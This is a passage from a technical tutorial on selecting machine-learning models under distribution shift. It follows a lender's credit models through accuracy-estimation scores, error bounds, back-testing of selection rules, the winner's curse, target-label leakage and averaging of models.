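3. If the fit is good, apply its slope and intercept to each candidate's ID accuracy.

On FMoW, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, compared with 0.952 and −0.163 for the accuracy line. For a model with 60% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts an OOD accuracy of 54.8%, and the accuracy line predicts 53.1%.

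This version ranks the candidates the same way as ID accuracy does, so it is useful for selection as a check on the default rule. On Camelyon17, the agreement line's $R^2$ was only 0.226, a correct sign that ID accuracy was a poor guide there.

A second version can change the order. For each pair of candidates $i$ and $j$, it uses

$$\frac{u_i+u_j}{2}=\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_T)+\hat a\left(\frac{v_i+v_j}{2}-\Phi^{-1}(\text{agr}_S)\right)$$

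where $u$ is a model's unknown target accuracy on the probit scale, $v$ is its ID accuracy on the same scale, $\text{agr}$ is the pair's agreement and $\hat a$ is the fitted slope. With three or more models, least squares gives a value for each $u$. Suppose three models each have 80% ID accuracy, and every pair agrees on 80% of ID inputs. On the target, models 1 and 2 agree on 75% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 70%, and 2 and 3 on 60%. The estimated target accuracies are 83%, 66% and 54%. Model 1 comes first because it agrees most with the others, which is a good reason to prefer it unless the models share a mistake. If most of the lender's candidates relied on the broker channel, this method would favour them.

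The second version had an average error of 1.3 points on FMoW, slightly better than ATC's 1.5 in the same test. On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the lines fit poorly, the error was about 5 points. The method also works on checkpoints from a single training run, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two image data sets. But the lines matched only for neural networks, not for random forests, linear models or nearest neighbours, so the lender shouldn't rely on the method for its boosted trees.

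### An upper bound from disagreement

Rosenfeld and Garg aim for a cautious limit on a model's error instead of a best estimate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy $\hat\Delta$ is the critic's rate of disagreement on the target minus its rate on the source. With $n_S$ labelled source examples and $n_T$ target inputs, the model's target error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

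$$\hat\varepsilon_S+\hat\Delta+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}$$

Suppose a model has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. With 2,000 source examples, 2,000 target examples and $\delta=0.05$, the bound on target error is $10+20+6=36\%$, where 20 is the difference between the two disagreement rates and 6 is the allowance for sampling error. The model should therefore be right on at least 64% of the target.

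The bound holds if the true labels' discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this plausible because they train the critic to make its discrepancy as large as possible. But the critic is a simple linear classifier built on the network's features or outputs, so the condition can fail if the true labels change in a way that no such classifier can match.

In image experiments, the bound held almost every time, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. The few failures involved one type of learned features. Earlier methods, including ATC, gave accurate estimates on average but tended to overestimate accuracy most where it was lowest. An analyst could pick the candidate with the lowest error bound to limit the worst plausible result, but this would favour a mediocre model with a tight bound over a good one with a loose bound.

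### How well the scores rank models

*ODP-Bench* tests ten scores that use unlabelled target data, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted data sets. It measures the rank correlation between each score and the models' true accuracy, and counts a score as effective if that correlation is above 0.7. The table shows one data set with synthetic corruptions, such as blur and noise, and three with natural shifts.

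| Score | What it uses | CIFAR-10-C (corruptions) | FMoW | iWildCam | ImageNet-Vid (video frames) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Confidence above a threshold | 0.951 | 0.964 | 0.669 | −0.095 |
| Difference of confidences | Change in average confidence | 0.884 | 0.172 | 0.341 | −0.690 |
| Agreement | Agreement between models | 0.991 | 0.859 | 0.508 | 0.654 |
| Neighbourhood invariance | Stability on altered copies of an image | 0.818 | 0.299 | 0.540 | 0.556 |
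| COT | Distance between predicted target labels and source labels | 0.980 | 0.681 | 0.190 | 0.743 |
| COTT | COT with a threshold | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| Nuclear norm | Confidence and variety of predictions | 0.934 | 0.716 | 0.103 | 0.712 |
| MaNo | Another norm of the predictions | 0.836 | −0.305 | 0.023 | 0.606 |
| Dispersion | Separation of predicted classes | 0.903 | 0.678 | 0.273 | 0.648 |
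| MDE | Average energy of the outputs | −0.832 | −0.674 | 0.012 | −0.597 |

Nine of the ten scores were effective on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, but only four were on those of ImageNet-C and two on those of TinyImageNet-C. On other kinds of shift, four were effective on FMoW, three on ImageNet-Vid and none on iWildCam. The scores did worst on data sets with strong spurious features. When models were tested on CheXpert chest X-rays from a group of patients for whom models do badly, the average correlation was −0.248. *ODP-Bench* suggests that models are overconfident about such groups.

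Some of the low figures are easy to misread. The benchmark's version of difference of confidences leaves out source accuracy, so a weak model whose confidence barely changes can rank above a strong one whose confidence falls. MDE's correlations are mostly negative, so reversing its rankings would help on many data sets. But the correlations are positive on others, and an analyst without labels wouldn't know which case applied.

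FMoW is the only one of the four with images from later years. The temporal shift in ImageNet-Vid is between frames of a video. ATC and COTT did very well on FMoW, but ID accuracy does too. The benchmark doesn't test ID accuracy, but in the study by Baek and colleagues, its correlation with OOD accuracy on the probit scale was 0.999 on FMoW and 0.86 on iWildCam. The best scores in the benchmark's table were 0.964 and 0.669. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and different kinds of correlation, but it gives no evidence that unlabelled images improved on the default rule.

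ATC was also less reliable among the top candidates in one test on NICO++, a dataset of photographs with changing backgrounds. Its rank correlation was 0.952 over all models but 0.455 among the models it ranked highest.

### When the labels change and the inputs don't

Suppose January's applications look exactly like the old ones, but a recession has made many previously safe borrowers default. All the importance weights are 1, and the models are as confident and agree as often as before. The imputer gives the labels that would have been right last year, and the critic finds no difference between the old and new applications. Apart from sampling error, every estimate equals the model's accuracy on old loans.

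The methods can also fail when the inputs do change. In the earlier example with the debt ratio and the broker channel, January's applications are identical in Futures 2 and 3, so every method gives the same estimate in both. The estimates below assume large samples, models with calibrated confidence on old loans, and an imputer and critic that use the same two features.

| | Model A (debt ratio) | Model B (broker channel) |
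|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting or pseudo-labels | 48% | 77% |
| Difference of confidences | 80% | 90% |
| Minimum accuracy from disagreement discrepancy | 32% | 42% |
| True accuracy in Future 2 | 80% | 10% |
| True accuracy in Future 3 | 20% | 90% |

All these methods favour B, which is the right choice in Future 3 but has a regret of 70 points in Future 2. Even the cautious bound fails in Future 2, where B's accuracy is 10%, below the supposed minimum of 42%. The lender would still see that the two models disagree far more often than before. Until the first outcomes arrive, it could lend less to applicants on whom they disagree.

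## Testing a selection rule on past shifts before using it

The lender now has several selection rules, which may pick different models. It can compare them by back-testing: it goes back to a past date, applies each rule using only the data available then, and checks how the chosen models performed afterwards. Unlike the time-based splits described earlier, which score the candidate models, a back-test scores the rule used to choose among them.

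### The procedure

1. Pick several past cut-off dates. For a model that will move to a new place, leave out one past region at a time instead.
2. At each cut-off, train every candidate on the data available on that date. Outcomes take six months to appear, so at the end of month 24 the lender can use loans from months 1–18.
3. Apply every rule to the same candidates. The rules' validation data must also come from months 1–18.
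4. Score all the candidates on the loans that followed, here those from months 25–27, and record each rule's regret.

Random choice, the best ID accuracy and the oracle again serve as reference points. So does the latest model, which is trained on the most recent data and can be chosen without comparing models.

Suppose that the lender back-tests three rules at four cut-offs, and that a temporary relief scheme changed who defaulted in months 31–33. The table shows regret in percentage points.

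| Cut-off (end of month) | Months of use | Best ID accuracy | Best accuracy in the latest quarter | Latest model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 25–27 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 27 | 28–30 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 31–33 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 33 | 34–36 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Mean | | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.65 |

Validating on the latest quarter has the lowest mean regret but also the largest single regret, 4.2 points, which is worse than random choice in the same period. A lender that could not withstand a bad quarter might prefer to pick the model with the best ID accuracy, since that rule's regret never exceeded 1.8 points.

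Four cut-offs are too few to settle which rule is better. The regrets of the latest-quarter rule have a standard deviation of 2.0 points, so their mean has a standard error of 1.0. With four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −2.0 to 4.4. Regret can't be negative, so the interval is effectively 0 to 4.4 points. Even this is rough, because the formula assumes the regrets follow a bell curve, and three small regrets and one large one don't appear to.

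Comparing two rules at the same cut-offs removes some of the noise, but not enough here to tell which rule is better. The latest-quarter rule beats choosing by best ID accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with an interval from 3.2 points better to 2.6 points worse. If the differences kept varying this much, the lender would need about 140 quarters, or 35 years, to narrow the interval to 0.3 points either side. Neighbouring cut-offs also share most of their training data, so four of them provide less information than four unrelated shifts would.

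### A rule tested on new data sets

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) reports a stricter test on image collections. For each target domain in VLCS and Office-Home, Zaveri trained models with 64 hyperparameter settings, tested them all on the target, and used the results to design a selection rule. The rule keeps the 16 settings with the best pooled validation accuracy. It then leaves out each source domain in turn and picks the setting with the highest mean accuracy minus standard deviation across the left-out domains.

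Zaveri then fixed the rule and applied it to 14 target domains from two new collections, Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) and SVIRO (car interiors). It beat pooled validation by 0.097 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3. In all 14 cases, its choice scored better on the left-out source domains than pooled validation's choice.

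The results on the first two collections also show why a back-test should record regret. Mean accuracy on left-out domains had a higher average rank correlation with target accuracy than mean minus standard deviation did (0.824 compared with 0.747), but it also had higher regret (2.1 points compared with 1.2). Pooled validation did best on both measures, with a correlation of 0.874 and a regret of 0.9 points.

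Choosing the rule with the best record didn't help either. For each of four collections, Zaveri picked whichever of ten rules did best on the other three and applied it to that collection. This was 0.425 points worse on average than always using pooled validation, mostly because of a 1.9-point loss on VLCS.

On 11 of the 14 new domains, the rule with the 16-setting shortlist did better than pooled validation with some seeds and worse with others. Averaging over more seeds would have made the result for each domain more precise, but it would not have made up for the small number of collections, because it adds no new shifts.

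Zaveri noticed afterwards that the rule won five times out of eight when it picked one of pooled validation's top eight settings, and lost all six times when it picked a lower-ranked one. Restricting the rule to those top eight might help, but an independent test would need different collections, because the idea came from the results on these.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose the lender has 100 candidates that are all right on exactly 90% of loans, with independent errors, and measures each on 1,000 validation loans. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of

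$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{1000}}\approx0.95\text{ points}$$

The largest of 100 independent draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51. The winner's measured accuracy is therefore about $2.51\times0.95=2.4$ points too high. This overestimate, called the winner's curse, would lead the lender to expect 92.4% accuracy from a model that delivers 90%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula that also covers candidates of unequal quality. The winner's measured gain overstates its true gain by

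$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K+\mathbb{E}[c]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws. The last term is an error shared by all the candidates, and it averages zero on a fresh selection set. In the lender's example $h^2$ is 0. If the candidates' true accuracies also had a standard deviation of 0.95 points, $h^2$ would be 0.5, the overstatement would fall to 1.7 points, and the winner would really be 1.7 points better than the average candidate. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) likewise proves that real differences can only reduce this bias.

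Candidates normally share validation examples and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the overstatement. An unusually easy sample, for example, raises every candidate's score, not just one. If the errors of each pair of candidates have a correlation of $\rho$, the overstatement falls from 2.4 points to $2.4\sqrt{1-\rho}$ points. At a correlation of 0.75, the overstatement is 1.2 points, and two candidates disagree on 4.5% of loans, compared with 18% when their errors are independent.

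*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured how much selection raises reported scores on 2,047 tabular data sets with a median of about 1,900 rows. Choosing a model configuration by its test score raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. The seed effect disappeared by 5,000 rows. Some of the gain from choosing a configuration remained at 100,000 rows, because some algorithms really were better.

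The usual remedy is for the lender to pick the winner on one set of loans and then score only that model on a second hold-out set that played no part in training or selection. On 1,000 new loans from the same distribution, the expected score is the true 90%, with a standard error of 0.95 points. When data are scarce, the lender can instead use the correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024), which gives valid inference about the winner however the candidates' errors depend on each other. Both methods correct for selection, but not for a later change in the data.

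The later loans in a back-test act as a second hold-out for the chosen model, but not for the chosen rule, because the lender uses them to choose it. Suppose the lender compared ten equally good rules, and each rule's mean regret had a standard error of 1 point, with independent errors. The rule that scored best would look about 1.5 points better than it is, which is more than the winning rule's entire mean regret in the example. The lender should therefore compare only a few rules and keep at least one cut-off out of the comparison.

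### Hidden use of target labels

A hold-out stops being independent when someone uses it to make decisions. In research on distribution shift, the target labels exist, so they can influence the choice. A researcher might use the OOD test set to tune a hyperparameter, such as the number of retained units in Banerjee and colleagues' circuit score. They might also report whichever estimator ranked the models best there, or drop candidates that did badly.

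Domain adaptation trains models on labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023) say in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* that many papers in this field tuned their methods on target test labels. To measure how much this matters, they trained six adaptation methods on 21 shifts and chose among the resulting models with 15 different scores and with an oracle.

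| How they chose the model | Average target accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adaptation, target test labels (oracle) | 69.9% |
| Adaptation, V-measure (a score for cluster quality) | 66.3% |
| Adaptation, source validation accuracy | 65.6% |
| No adaptation, source validation accuracy | 63.5% |
| Adaptation, worst of the 15 scores | 25.9% |

Adaptation seems to gain 6.4 points with the oracle, but it gains only 2.1 with source validation accuracy. With V-measure, the gain is 2.8, but that figure is slightly optimistic because Ericsson and colleagues used target results to identify V-measure as the best of 15 scores.

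A score's performance in one setting also poorly predicted its performance in another. A second clustering score, the adjusted Rand index, had a rank correlation of 0.62 with target accuracy in these tests, but −0.32 in a setting where the methods could no longer use the source data. For one method, the models selected using this index had an average accuracy of 1.6%, even though the candidates included the unadapted model, which had an accuracy of 56.5%.

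Some researchers still report results from oracle selection, which chooses models using validation data from the test domain. *Moment Alignment* (2025) puts these results in its main text and those from source validation in an appendix, arguing that practitioners would rarely deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data. That is reasonable for a hospital that can label a few hundred new scans first, but a lender has to wait months for its labels. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensors, reports both kinds of selection but says that oracle selection is not a valid way to compare methods. Nakai and colleagues use no information about the shifted test images in selection. They also decide before the test whether a high or low value of each score counts as good, so they can't reverse a score that turns out to rank the models backwards.

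The lender could make similar mistakes in a back-test, because its analysts know what happened after each cut-off. If they add a model designed for relief schemes after seeing the failure in months 31–33, the result at that cut-off no longer tests their procedure. A pretrained model released last year can also leak information into a back-test with a cut-off three years ago if its training data included events after that cut-off. The analysts should write down the candidates, the rules and the performance measure before scoring anything, and record every later change.

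### Learning which algorithm suits which shift

Another approach is to learn a selection rule from many shifts. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a small network to predict which training algorithm would work best on a data set before any model is trained on it. The candidates are standard training, oversampling rare groups, undersampling common ones, and two methods that give rare groups more weight or a wider margin.

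The network is trained on hundreds of artificial tasks, made by resampling data sets such as CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Each task has a known amount of label shift, covariate shift and spurious correlation. The network receives these amounts, along with the number of examples, the number of input dimensions and a measure of how easily a model can pick up the spurious feature. It learns to mark every algorithm whose worst-group error is within 5 points of the best, where a group is a combination of class and spurious attribute.

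| Choice of algorithm | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.4% | 43.1% | 66.6% | 67.1% |
| Best single algorithm on the training tasks | 51.3% | 42.4% | 62.7% | 63.6% |
| OOD-Chameleon | 47.7% | 39.0% | 55.8% | 58.3% |
| Oracle | 44.9% | 36.4% | 53.7% | 55.9% |

The table shows worst-group error (lower is better) for one pretrained network per data type. The learned rule cut the regret of the best single algorithm by more than half on all four data sets. It learned from CelebA tasks before the MetaShift test and from CivilComments tasks before the MultiNLI test, so it wasn't just memorising one data set. But part of the gain reflects a weak baseline. Undersampling on every task would have given errors of 49.8% on CelebA and 40.1% on MetaShift, though nobody could have known that in advance.

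Jiang and Teney describe the method as a proof of concept. It handles two classes and a two-valued attribute, and the main experiments require labels for that attribute. They left tests on real shifts, such as those in WILDS, for future work. They trained the selector on hundreds of tasks, but the lender has only four cut-offs, so it couldn't train one on its own history. It would have to simulate shifts, and the selector would be useful only if next year's shift resembled one of them.

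### Averaging instead of choosing

The lender can also combine models. Averaging their predictions has a guarantee that holds under any shift. For $m$ predictions $f_i$ with average $\bar f$, and any outcome $y$,

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1m\sum_i(f_i-y)^2-\frac1m\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the average prediction is the members' mean squared error minus the variance of their predictions. Suppose two models give a borrower default probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the borrower defaults. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.34. The average prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25, which is lower than that mean but higher than the better model's error. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the members share, such as relying on the broker channel.

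Averaging the parameters of one network during training gives a single model, which takes no more compute to run than the same network without averaging. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) averages the parameters after every training step, from when validation loss stops falling until it has clearly begun to rise. *Ensemble of Averages* (Arpit, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple moving average that starts near the beginning of training, then averages the predictions of several such models. The table gives mean accuracy on unseen domains over five DomainBed collections. RegNetY-16GF is a larger network than ResNet-50 and was pretrained on 3.6 billion images.

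| Method | ResNet-50 | RegNetY-16GF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 64.0% | 70.6% |
| Averaged predictions of separate runs | 66.8% | 74.7% |
| SWAD | 66.9% | 73.2% |
| Moving average of parameters | 66.5% | 75.6% |
| Averaged predictions of moving averages | 68.0% | 76.6% |

On the same five collections, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's oracle, which chose hyperparameters using target labels, reached 65.3% with ResNet-50. Averaging therefore gained more than the oracle did, although the oracle used only the final checkpoint of each run.

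Averaging also makes it easier to choose a checkpoint. On Terra Incognita, the rank correlation between validation and target accuracy within a run was 0.03 to 0.30 for ordinary checkpoints and 0.52 to 0.90 for moving averages. But Arpit and colleagues found that the correlation stayed poor across independently trained models, so averaging doesn't solve the problem of choosing among them.

In recent tests, averaging checkpoints still did better than choosing one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, developed a rule that picks the checkpoint with the most reliable probabilities among those within half a point of the best source accuracy. On Office-Home, a version of SWAD that averages saved checkpoints reached 62.62%, compared with 60.97% for their rule. On two collections not used to develop it, the rule raised accuracy over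 the default by an average of 0.21 points, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.50, but 14% of runs across all three collections lost at least a point.

*PairCLIP-SWA* (Nakib, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from one training run of a deepfake detector. The checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, 98.43%, scored 88.85% on a separate test set. The final parameter average ranked last on validation but scored 94.76% on the test. Selection noise alone is unlikely to explain a fall of almost 10 points. The selected checkpoint had started to reject genuine photographs, including 21.1% of those in the test set.

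Averaging parameters works only if the models are closely related. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that averaging separately pretrained language models gave almost random performance, but averaging after continued pretraining slightly beat an ensemble.

The evidence for averaging is also weaker for shifts over time than for shifts in image style, because neither parameter averaging on Wild-Time nor Madaan and colleagues' averages of past versions gave a consistent gain.

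The lender can't average the parameters of its boosted trees with those of its neural network, but it can average the default probabilities they predict. It can include this average in the back-test as a fourth option, using models trained on the same data at each cut-off. The average may beat every individual candidate, which would make its regret negative.
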